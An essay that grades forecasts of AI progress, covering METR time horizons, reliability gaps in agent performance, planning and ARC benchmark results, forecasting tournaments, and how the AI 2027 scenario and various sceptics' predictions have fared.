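Naam believes the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. But METR's trend predicts growth by a factor of only 2.2 over those four months. If researchers gave agents somewhat harder work over the summer, that could have hidden much of the improvement.

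OpenAI's success rates for March and October cover a longer period. Fitting the same kind of curve to each month gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons would have grown 3.8 times in those seven months. The 50% horizon grew at one doubling every five months, somewhat slower than METR's latest trend but faster than the seven-month trend METR reported in 2025. The 80% horizon hardly moved. On this reading, the gap is widening slowly for tasks that agents complete half the time, and quickly for tasks they complete 80% of the time, where people could nearly depend on them.

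The assumed doubling pace shifts a forecast of reliability by about six years. The 80% horizon would have to double 4.9 times to grow from 16 minutes to eight hours. Agents would reach eight hours around the spring of 2028 at METR's pace, but not until 2034 at the pace of the 80% horizon in the table, one doubling every 19 months.

The evidence for that slow pace is weak, though. Changing one of March's success rates by two points can put that month's 80% horizon anywhere between 6 and 22 minutes, and October's is just as uncertain. The true growth could therefore be anywhere from zero to fourfold. Results for tasks of 10 to 30 minutes would give a much better estimate than these longer bands, and a fixed sample of tasks would remove the effect of changes in what people delegate.

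The two views also lead to different predictions. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon should reach about 50 minutes by April 2027 if the gap is constant, but about 20 minutes if the slow trend continues.

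## A test case from 2024: could the failures of early agents be fixed?

Nobody can check until April 2027 whether the gap between benchmarks and OpenAI's records is widening, but an older disagreement about agents can already be judged. In June 2024 a writer gave two explanations for why agents kept failing, described evidence that would help distinguish them, and published probabilities. Much of that evidence arrived within six months.

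### Agents that got stuck in loops

AutoGPT and BabyAGI, released within weeks of each other in spring 2023, were free scaffolds that called OpenAI's models. A user gave AutoGPT a goal, and it had the model split the goal into steps, write its own instructions for each step and continue until the model judged the goal complete. BabyAGI kept a to-do list, which the model extended and reordered after every task.

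Many people expected such scaffolds to turn chatbots into useful agents quickly. In May 2023, 43 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus (2023) estimated when someone would first report that an agent like AutoGPT had done significant real-world harm. Their median date was May 2024. This suggests they expected agents to matter soon, though an agent can do harm without being very competent. *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, a list of one writer's expectations, called AutoGPT "pretty bad" but also predicted that agents would become more important.

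Manifold's *Will AutoGPT-style AI Agents mostly work before the end of 2024?* describes early agents that would "go off the rails and get stuck in loops" when given a complex task, so most people preferred to use the model directly. Manifold users bet play money on questions, and the price serves as a probability. The question's creator had in mind tasks like summarizing the state of an industry, where an agent would search the web, read, search again based on what it had found, and produce something better than a single search could. The creator planned to decide the outcome by trying the agents and considering how commonly people used them, and told traders that this was "fundamentally a subjective assessment". In September 2024, traders put the chance of a yes at 20%.

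### Random slips or a missing ability

In *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024), the pseudonymous author Egg Syntax asked whether large language models (LLMs) were capable of general reasoning or only appeared to be. Egg Syntax defined general reasoning as careful step-by-step thought that also works in new situations.

The AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken thought early agents failed simply because small errors compounded over many steps. If so, larger models with lower error rates should fix the problem.

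The other explanation was that models lacked the ability to plan in unfamiliar situations and had been relying instead on the vast number of examples in their training data. Egg Syntax thought this was the most plausible reason AutoGPT and BabyAGI had disappointed. If neither larger models nor better scaffolds could supply the ability, very capable AI would need at least one more breakthrough, and forecasts that extended straight lines on graphs would predict it too early.

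Egg Syntax expected the next generation of models to be highly informative. If GPT-4 was close to being able to reason through many steps, GPT-5 should be much better at it. If GPT-5 barely improved, that would strengthen the case that the inability would last.

### Blocks, meetings and colored grids

The most striking evidence for a missing ability came from Blocksworld, a classic planning puzzle in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a required order, one block at a time. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested language models on 600 problems with three to five blocks, which take 2 to 16 steps to solve. GPT-4 solved about 35% of them. The researchers then disguised the same problems by replacing words with unrelated ones, such as "feast" for an action, and GPT-4 solved one of the 600. With a worked example, it solved 4.3%, the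 best result on the disguised problems of any ordinary language model they tested.

Compounding errors can't easily explain this drop, since the disguise doesn't add any steps. For an eight-step plan, a 35% success rate implies a 12% chance of error per step, while a success rate of one in 600 implies 55%, so the change in wording alone would have had to more than quadruple the error rate. GPT-4 reached only 10% even when the prompt explained how to translate the disguised problem back into ordinary Blocksworld.

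Egg Syntax noted that the disguise conflicts with normal English usage and that people would struggle with it too. Even with plain wording, only 78% of 50 people in an earlier study solved the problem they tried. A model's failure on the disguised version therefore doesn't by itself show that it lacks an ability people have.

The scheduling evidence was much weaker. It came from the Natural Plan benchmark, which tests models on arranging trips and meetings. A commenter soon found serious faults in it. One meeting problem required a journey between two neighborhoods in San Francisco without giving the travel time, and its official solution left out a person the solver was supposed to meet. Another problem called for a 14-day trip with 5 days in Bucharest, 4 in London and 7 in Reykjavik, which is 16 days unless each travel day counts for both cities. Egg Syntax added a warning to the post.

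The third piece of evidence was ARC-AGI-1, a set of colored-grid puzzles on which GPT-4o scored about 5% when it answered directly. *ARC Prize 2025 (2026)*, a technical report on the contest based on these puzzles, states that two people who tried the original private set scored 97% and 98%. Two people are a small sample, but the gap was about 90 percentage points. Greenblatt's scaffold, which had GPT-4o write thousands of programs per puzzle, had already shown that software around the model could close much of that gap.

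### What Chollet and Kambhampati argued

François Chollet, who created ARC, thinks of a language model as a store of millions of small programs absorbed from human text. Given a prompt, the model retrieves one and applies it. In his view, a model with enough training data can reach any level of skill at a familiar task, but it can't produce a new program for a new task. So he expected larger models of the same kind to keep doing badly on ARC, and did not expect them ever to do the work of AI researchers.

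Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, similarly argued that ordinary language models perform "approximate retrieval", which can't solve planning in a general and robust way. But he and his colleagues proposed that a model could still help by suggesting plans for a separate program to check, so that only correct plans get through. This combination had reached 82% on part of the Blocksworld test. A model could also translate a problem into formal language for a conventional planner. One such planner, Fast Downward, solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each.

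Both men made a claim about models trained mainly to continue text. The evidence available in mid-2024 supported that claim fairly well. Neither man ruled out a system that combined such a model with some form of search or checking.

### Five probabilities and an early update

Egg Syntax gave five forecasts in June 2024 and revised them that November in *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024):

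| Forecast | June 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models keep improving on Blocksworld and ARC as they scale | 75% | 100% |
| Models on their own reach 85% on ARC before hybrid systems do | 10% | 20% |
| The next generation (GPT-5, Claude 4) reaches 85% with Python and a loop | 60% | 75% |
| The generation after that (GPT-6, Claude 5) does so | 75% | 90% |
| The current architecture, with scaffolds and tools, becomes able to do original AI research | 65% | 80% |

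The 85% mark was the threshold for ARC's grand prize. Egg Syntax limited the systems with Python to 10,000 calls per puzzle, and assumed that training computation would grow as much with each generation as it had from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The research forecast had no such conditions, and the author admitted that it couldn't really be made into a precise question.

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024 and trained to reason at length before answering, prompted the revision. Valmeekam and colleagues tested it within a week. It solved 97.8% of the plain Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. In case the disguise had appeared in its training data, they made a new version using random strings of characters, and o1-preview still solved 37.3% of those problems.

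The ARC results were less impressive. On the public puzzles, o1-preview scored 21.2% against 9% for GPT-4o, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary model, had also reached 21%.

Egg Syntax concluded that the strongest evidence against general reasoning no longer held, but the revisions were moderate. Moving from 65% to 80% multiplies the odds by about 2.2, which means treating the new evidence as roughly twice as likely if AI would go on to do original research as if it would not. The two middle forecasts about ARC imply ratios of 2 and 3. Someone who had treated disguised Blocksworld as the decisive test might have moved further, but it was only one puzzle, and o1-preview had used far more computation per answer than the earlier models.

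The result also didn't fit either original explanation very well. Valmeekam and colleagues guessed that o1 was a modified GPT-4o with additional reinforcement learning, not a much larger model. If so, scaling alone hadn't fixed the problem, although the error-rate explanation predicted that it would. The inability also didn't last, contrary to the other explanation. GPT-4o may really have lacked something that a new kind of training then supplied, a possibility the June forecasts hadn't separated from general progress.

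### ARC after o1-preview

A preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored much higher that December. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives its scores on 100 unpublished ARC-AGI-1 puzzles as 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The second run cost about $4,560 per puzzle at prices OpenAI set later, while a person would solve one for roughly $5. OpenAI had trained this version on three quarters of ARC's public training puzzles, and the o3 it sold from April 2025 was a different model.

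Chollet accepted the result as a breakthrough. He thought o3 assembled new programs by searching through possible chains of reasoning, which earlier models could not do. He also saw the result as proof that new ideas were necessary, because no amount of extra computation would have got GPT-4 to the same score. He said his account of how o3 worked was speculation, but his claim about GPT-4 fits the slow progress of ordinary models on ARC, from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024.

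Chollet also predicted that o3 might score under 30% on the next version of the test, even with heavy computation. That version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025 with puzzles in the same format. At least two members of the public had solved each puzzle within two attempts, according to an announcement by ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt quoted in Willison (2025). Ordinary language models scored 0%. In May, Chollet and colleagues reported that o3 scored 3%.

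That gap closed in about 18 months. By December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%. ARC Prize (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on its own and 54% in a scaffold by the company Poetiq that had the model repeatedly check and revise its answers. ARC Prize expected developers to build such loops into their systems. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

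Some of this rise may come from the models' familiarity with the format. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons for longer, the model used ARC's color codes correctly even though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colors. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training had included plenty of ARC data, but couldn't tell how much this had helped. Familiarity probably doesn't explain all of the rise, because GPT-6 Astra also did well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize found that it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

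### Grading the forecasts

The first forecast was correct under any interpretation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ARC score and the larger Llama models' gains on plain Blocksworld would have been enough to confirm it, even without o1-preview.

The forecast that gave models alone a 10% chance of reaching 85% before hybrid systems is hard to grade. The preview of o3 scored 87.5% six months later, and the best rival result that ARC Prize mentioned was 81%, from a large ensemble of contest entries. By those scores, models alone got there first, but the 87.5% run exceeded the leaderboard's spending limit and used 1,024 samples per puzzle. And if Chollet was right about how o3 worked, OpenAI had trained it to do internally what Greenblatt's scaffold had done from outside, so the forecast's distinction between models and hybrids no longer clearly applied.

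The 60% forecast has a related problem. A model released before GPT-5 reached the forecast score without Python and without the expected increase in training computation. GPT-5 with Python and 10,000 calls per puzzle could very probably have reached 85% too. Reviewing the post 18 months later, Egg Syntax noted that Gemini 3 Deep Think had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1. So the forecast was probably right about the score, but wrong that scaffolding would make the difference.

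The generation after that very likely doesn't need Python and a loop to reach 85% on the original ARC-AGI, since GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

The forecast about original AI research depends on how much the AI must do alone. According to Anthropic's own index, its Claude models led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, which is enough for a yes if supervised work counts. METR's staff gave poor marks to the evaluations that models designed, which suggests a no if the AI must also choose worthwhile research questions.

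These ambiguities change the score a lot. If every forecast except the 10% one resolves as yes, the average Brier score for the June probabilities is 0.08 when o3 counts as a hybrid and 0.24 when it counts as a model on its own. The first score would be very good, and the second would be barely better than answering 50% to everything.

### The reliability problems that remained

A model that can solve a new kind of problem may still fail at it often. In a reply under the November update, Egg Syntax expected o1-preview to have the same sorts of reliability problems as other models, but less often.

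Valmeekam and colleagues had already given o1-preview 110 larger Blocksworld problems in plain wording, with plans of 20 to 40 steps. It solved 24%, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 steps. On the small problems, it had solved 97.8%. If those took eight steps on average, it made about one error in 360 steps, and at that rate it would have completed 92% of 30-step plans. Its error rate per step must have risen steeply with plan length, though a cap on how long it could reason may have contributed.

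The researchers also altered 100 problems so that no plan could solve them. In plain Blocksworld, o1-preview recognized 27% of these as impossible, produced a complete but invalid plan for 54%, and returned an empty plan for the rest. It never called a solvable problem impossible, so its warnings could be trusted. With the random strings, it flagged 16% of the impossible problems and 11.5% of the solvable ones, so a warning was only weak evidence that a problem was impossible. People sometimes delegate impossible tasks, and an agent with this weakness would waste a lot of effort on them.

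Egg Syntax objected strongly that this paper seemed to move the goalposts, because Kambhampati's group had turned to cost and guarantees once a model did well on their original test. The complaint has some merit, but the group had called for external checking before o1 existed. For anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, whether a plan is guaranteed to work matters more than whether the model is really reasoning. However, the results describe one early reasoning model, and current ones may do much better.

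The o3 results show a similar limit. Using 172 times as much computation only cut its failure rate on the unpublished puzzles by about half, from 24.3% to 12.5%. Some of the public puzzles it still failed were easy for people, so its remaining errors were not all random slips that more attempts would remove.

*General Reasoning in LLMs*, Egg Syntax's later introduction to the series, treats the original question as settled. It gives an 85% chance that models will contribute meaningfully to AI research if progress continues as expected. It also reports that models can do scientific research in invented toy worlds, though unreliably, and argues from METR's trend that they will probably become reliable at the things they now do unreliably. That is a reasonable expectation for tasks like METR's, but the 80% horizon in OpenAI's internal records hardly changed in seven months, which is a reason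 to be less sure how soon it will happen on other kinds of task.

The traders on the AutoGPT question faced the same difficulty when 2024 ended. The question's creator thought o1 and similar models had learned to check their own reasoning without getting stuck in loops, a strong argument for yes. But few people seemed to use such tools outside coding. One trader replied that o1 in a loop worked better than older models but still lost track of the task. In April 2025 the question was still unresolved on Manifold, with the price at 17%. The creator was leaning toward settling it at 50% or 75%, which the site allows. A forecast of 17% scores 0.03 if the answer is no and 0.69 if it is yes, so a forecaster's apparent skill depended on how one person understood "mostly work".

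Grugett posed a narrower question in *Will AI agents be able to regularly code small features for us*. He asked whether, within a year, an agent could "fairly reliably" turn a paragraph of instructions into a code change that needed only a few comments, in under 30 minutes. He resolved the question as yes in July 2025, after Claude Code built a small feature for him and other users posted several examples of their own. One trader objected that Grugett's feature was closer to a snippet of code, and Grugett agreed that the answer wasn't obvious. He also found that agents usually failed at larger tasks that required real design. He tested only one task himself, and an agent that fails half the time would have a 50% chance of passing such a test.

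## The track record of forecasters

Egg Syntax's five forecasts were too few and too hard to grade to show how well people predict AI progress. Since 2021, larger groups have made forecasts under clearer rules, mostly about test scores, and enough of these have resolved that we can look for a pattern in the errors.

### Two exams that models passed early

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for a $5,000 prize pool on each question. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares their first forecasts with the results:

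| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in videos) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (classifying images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The results for MATH and MMLU were both far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, which may have made the forecasters look more confident than they were. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that his 90% interval for MMLU would have included the result without that limit, but he was fairly sure that his MATH interval would still have missed. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict MATH scores for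 2026, with no such limit. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

The MATH result came out on the day the forecast resolved. Until then the best score had been about 7%. If the paper had appeared a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high, and nobody would now cite it as a famous failure, though the forecasters would still have failed to anticipate the coming jump in scores. A benchmark record changes only when someone publishes a result, so forecasting the record on a given date partly means forecasting when results will be published.

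Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023 and graded them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The best MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score fell at the 66th. Metaculus forecasters did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution. Forecasters outside the labs are sometimes predicting things that people inside already know, and one participant in the Hypermind contest skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score months before the public did.

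Steinhardt also checked his reasoning and found that he had named most of the sources of improvement on MATH but had forgotten that bigger models would also train on more data. The result also depended on a rule against calculators. Soon after the forecast closed, GPT-4 reached 84.3% by running code, nearly 15 points above the score used to resolve the forecast.

### Experts and superforecasters

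In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with strong records on general forecasting questions. They forecast 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 38 of these had resolved by September 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

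| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Steinhardt noticed that they had apparently missed a recent result, which was one reason for their error. In the tournament's first round, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, although a model had just reached 50.3%. They raised their forecasts in a later round.

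Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have failed badly on MATH. Because the AI quantities moved fast, a good overall record in this tournament is weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, which was more than being an expert did.

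### A newsletter's readers forecast 2025

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 forecasters on what would happen in 2025. Most came through the site's newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior and expecting fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Question | Value at start | Median forecast | Outcome |
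|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

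These benchmark forecasts were much better than those of 2021 and 2022. Two were almost exact, and the others included both overestimates and underestimates. The RE-Bench forecast of 1.1 was far closer to the actual score than the 0.73 that Pimpale and colleagues got by extending a curve. The forecasters had the advantage of knowing about o3, at least once the organizers added its scores to the survey several weeks after launch. Some answers show little care, though. A few people forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the maximum implied by information in the survey.

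The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because its starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date. Epoch puts the true rate at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. With that starting point, the growth the forecasters expected would have produced about $22 billion, which is still well below actual revenue.

The survey also included four yes-or-no questions on whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. Three have resolved, all as yes. The median forecasts for those three were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for biological and similar weapons. Their average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to each.

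### Forecasts for 2026

*Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from AI Futures Project, announced AI Digest's 2026 survey, which covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and uplift (how much AI speeds up people's work). The survey closes at the end of December. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* copies one of the survey's questions. Traders put 53% on a doubling time under four months and 5% on one over seven. METR's November figure of 3.6 months is close to the middle of that distribution. But the question allows new tasks only if they are a clear successor of comparable difficulty, so people may disagree about whether the November tasks count.

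Experts have been more cautious than traders. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of 339 experts, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the institute's survey from 20 April to 11 May. When the survey began, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

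On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. METR's November results suggest a horizon of about 5 hours for the best public models. All three medians were therefore probably too low.

The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December means doubling about every seven months, and at that pace the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. But the experts' median date for eight hours was 2030, which implies a doubling about every 21 months. They may have expected progress to slow, or expected METR to become unable to measure the horizon. The superforecasters gave 2028 as their date for eight hours.

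In surveys like this, the wording of a question can matter as much as the forecasters' judgment. The institute had to revise its launch report for the panel. According to comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the error came from a question that asked people to predict how others would later judge an outcome, which is different from predicting whether the outcome will happen.

### How *AI 2027* has been going

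*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario from April 2025, is unusually easy to check because it gave dates and numbers. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best score by then was 74.5%, so the gain was less than a fifth of what was predicted.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) tries to put all the predictions on one scale, where 1 means reality is on schedule and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. In February 2026 the group put the overall pace at about 0.65, but the number depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging categories gave 0.58 to 0.66, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The group preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result.

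The time horizon forecast is similarly ambiguous. METR's 80% horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the forecasters' April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph they had published, which contained an error. In August 2025, a commenter in a thread by tdko called GPT-5's 25-minute horizon strong evidence against that graph, which showed four hours by the end of the year. The commenter was right about 2025. The published forecast should be the one graded, because it is the one readers saw and acted on.

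Some predictions about use were accurate. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. In the scenario, agents sold as personal assistants struggled to find users and often bungled tasks, while coding agents began to change programming, which described 2025 well. But OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. AI's effect on the speed of AI research was also behind schedule, mostly because the group had since lowered its estimate of the initial effect.

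The grade has since risen from 0.65. In a July note, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who wrote the February assessment, put the pace at about 0.75, and the group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives a range of 0.7 to 0.9. But the later assessment dropped the old predictions, including the missed benchmark scores of mid-2025, so the rise partly reflects the change in what was counted. Dropping them is sensible for estimating the current pace, though it makes the figure too high as a grade of the original forecast.

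By November some readers thought AI progress was ahead of the scenario. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interpreted METR's study of Anthropic as putting progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*. That scenario predicted that AI would be speeding up the software side of AI research by 1.9 times at the end of 2026. METR's estimate was also about twofold, but it measured how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, and AI assistance probably caused most of that, not all. If it caused two thirds, the speedup due to AI was about 1.6. METR also said that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. I wouldn't count the prediction as met yet.

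### Greenblatt and Cotra change their minds

Ryan Greenblatt had thought an eight-hour time horizon was possible by August 2025. When GPT-5 fell far short of that, he shifted his forecast toward slower progress. He estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 210 days historically.

That was a fair reading of the data he had. Six months later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, compared with 3.6 hours for GPT-5 on the same tasks, so the horizon had doubled roughly every three and a half months. The eight-hour scenario was wrong about August 2025, but only by about half a year. Similarly, the AI Futures Project pushed back its forecasts for advanced AI during 2025, but in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5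 months respectively.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. In March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she called that much too low and guessed over 100 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported up to 27 hours. Judged by that figure, her January forecast was excellent and her March revision was less accurate.

This isn't quite a fair test. Her forecasts concerned METR's older tasks, and the new ones are harder. Adjusting for this could raise November's figure to about 42 hours, just above her January range of 15 to 40 but far below 100. Her March guess also assumed that METR could measure such long horizons, which she doubted. December isn't over, but going from 27 hours to 100 would normally take about seven months at METR's latest pace.

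She had good reasons to revise her forecast. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, at least some of the time, and agents elsewhere had built a web browser and a compiler. But the model had solved only four of the 19 reliably. Going from 12 hours to 100 in ten months also required a doubling every 3.3 months, starting from a very uncertain estimate. If that estimate was too high by chance, extending the fast trend from it would overshoot.

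Greenblatt and Cotra each revised their forecasts substantially after one new model, in opposite directions, and evidence from the following months went against both revisions. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that forecasters should give the latest model less weight than seems natural in the week it comes out.

Cotra also made ten qualitative forecasts in January, and scored them in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) with help from two AI models. In each of five areas she had named one achievement she thought 80% likely by the end of the year and a harder one she thought 20% likely:

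| Area | Given 80% | Given 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Done: finished a Pokémon game | Not done |
| Logistics | Unclear: plan a child's birthday party | Far off: plan a wedding for 100 guests |
| Video | Close | Not done |
| Game design | Probably done | Not done |
| Mathematics | Done: solved the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Arguably done: a publishable research paper |

If Cotra is well calibrated, about four items in the first column and one in the second should happen by the end of December. The results as of August were compatible with that. She judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% sooner than she had expected. Mathematics was well ahead, but logistics was only about on track, and she thought planning a wedding would expose agents' weak reliability and judgment. The outcome of the mathematics forecast depended on its exact wording. AI systems had settled more than a dozen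 open questions with machine-checked proofs or counterexamples, but several people told her that the systems couldn't yet explain the work well enough to write the paper.

### Forecasts that agents would disappoint

Sceptics are harder to grade because they tend to give fewer numbers. At the start of 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicted that companies would hype agents all year and that agents would stay far from reliable, except perhaps in narrow uses. Most of the evidence from that year supports his prediction. In METR's 2025 test on open-source projects, for example, none of the agent's code was ready to use without changes.

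But *AI 2027*, which forecast that AI would transform the world within three years, also predicted that agents in 2025 would be impressive in demonstrations and unreliable in practice. Because an enthusiast and a critic made the same prediction, its success is little evidence of which of them understands AI better. The two views differ about 2026 and 2027, which Marcus's forecast didn't cover.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said on a podcast in October 2025 that he thought the industry was over-predicting and that agents would need about a decade of work. When the host asked what the bottlenecks were, he answered, "Actually making it work" (quoted in FutureSearch, 2025). FutureSearch had helped write the timeline forecast behind *AI 2027*, but expected superhuman coding to take about three times as long as its co-authors expected.

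Karpathy's ten-year forecast can't be graded after 14 months, and the evidence so far is mixed. Agents' time horizon on checkable tasks has grown much faster than someone who expected their flaws to be fixed slowly over a decade would probably have guessed. But Hong found in November that none of six leading models met Epoch's standard for an employee, which is roughly the kind of failure Karpathy had in mind.

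The most detailed sceptical forecast is *A Bear Case*, which Thane Ruthenis posted on LessWrong in early 2025. Ruthenis expected reinforcement learning to turn models into reliable tools for some fixed kinds of task, but to fail outside them and carry over poorly to work that is hard to check. Ruthenis also predicted that reports of AI systems making discoveries on their own would prove misleading or cherry-picked.

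The prediction about discoveries has failed, at least in mathematics, where answers can be checked. Ruthenis doubted that longer reasoning would lead to mathematics "being solved", but said that if it did, the rest of the forecast might also be invalid. Ruthenis was too optimistic about FrontierMath, mostly expecting AI to beat the benchmark by the end of 2025, when the best score was 40.7%. The prediction that agents would stay weak at hard-to-check work has held up better. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, though the ratings had improved over the year.

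### Do people underrate tests and overrate use?

A common summary is that models improve on tests faster than people expect but become useful more slowly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says models are becoming impressive at the rate optimists predict and useful at the rate pessimists predict. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 survey largely supports him, except on the revenue question.

Counting the forecasts above gives a less tidy result. A forecast is "too low" here if more progress happened than the forecaster expected:

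| Forecasts | Too low | About right | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels on test scores, made in 2021–2022 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Panels on test scores, made since late 2024 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Named forecasters on test scores | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Practical use | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The first two rows contain Hypermind's forecasts for 2022 and 2023, the four tournament questions, the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey and the expert panel's horizon forecast. The third row contains Steinhardt's two forecasts for 2023, two from *AI 2027*, Cotra's from January and March, and one from a post discussed below. The last row covers AI companies' revenue and valuation, speedups in AI research, the popularity of assistants, and Cotra's logistics tasks. Someone else could reasonably move two or three of these forecasts to another column.

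Evidence from the early panels supports the claim about tests well, but evidence from recent ones is weaker. The named forecasters in this small group, most of whom follow AI closely, overshot about as often as they were right. People may have learned from the early misses, or those who now answer surveys about AI progress may be the people who expect it to be fast.

Of the named forecasts, only the one in *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post, has so far been too low. The post estimated that horizons were doubling every 3.5 months and expected growth to slow, with the doubling time returning toward seven months in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers had made rapid gains by spending a growing share of their computing budget on reinforcement learning, and that this share couldn't keep growing indefinitely. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowdown yet. The forecast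 has another year to come true, and its reasoning could be right even if the slowdown comes later than predicted.

There is little evidence for or against the claim about practical use, since it depends on what "use" means. Revenue grew faster than survey respondents expected, and revenue is surely evidence that people find something useful, but people can pay a lot for an agent they have to supervise. Forecasts of agents working alone have mostly been right or too high. Forecasters can therefore seem too optimistic about a given year if usefulness is measured in hours of unsupervised work, but not if it is measured in revenue.

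### Which questions get asked, and which forecasts get remembered

Most of these questions are about benchmark scores because those are easy to check. None of the panels above were asked to forecast pass^8 on a fixed set of tasks, or the share of delegated work that agents would finish without help. The closest to a reliability question was Adversarial CIFAR-10 in the 2021 set, which measures whether an image model still works when someone tries to fool it. Of the four questions in that set, it was the only one where progress was slower than forecast. One old question about images is very weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that forecasters who underestimated benchmark scores will also underestimate reliability.

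Cotra noted that she had picked the milestones on her list partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. If most forecasters do the same, their resolved questions will make progress look faster than it is across work in general.

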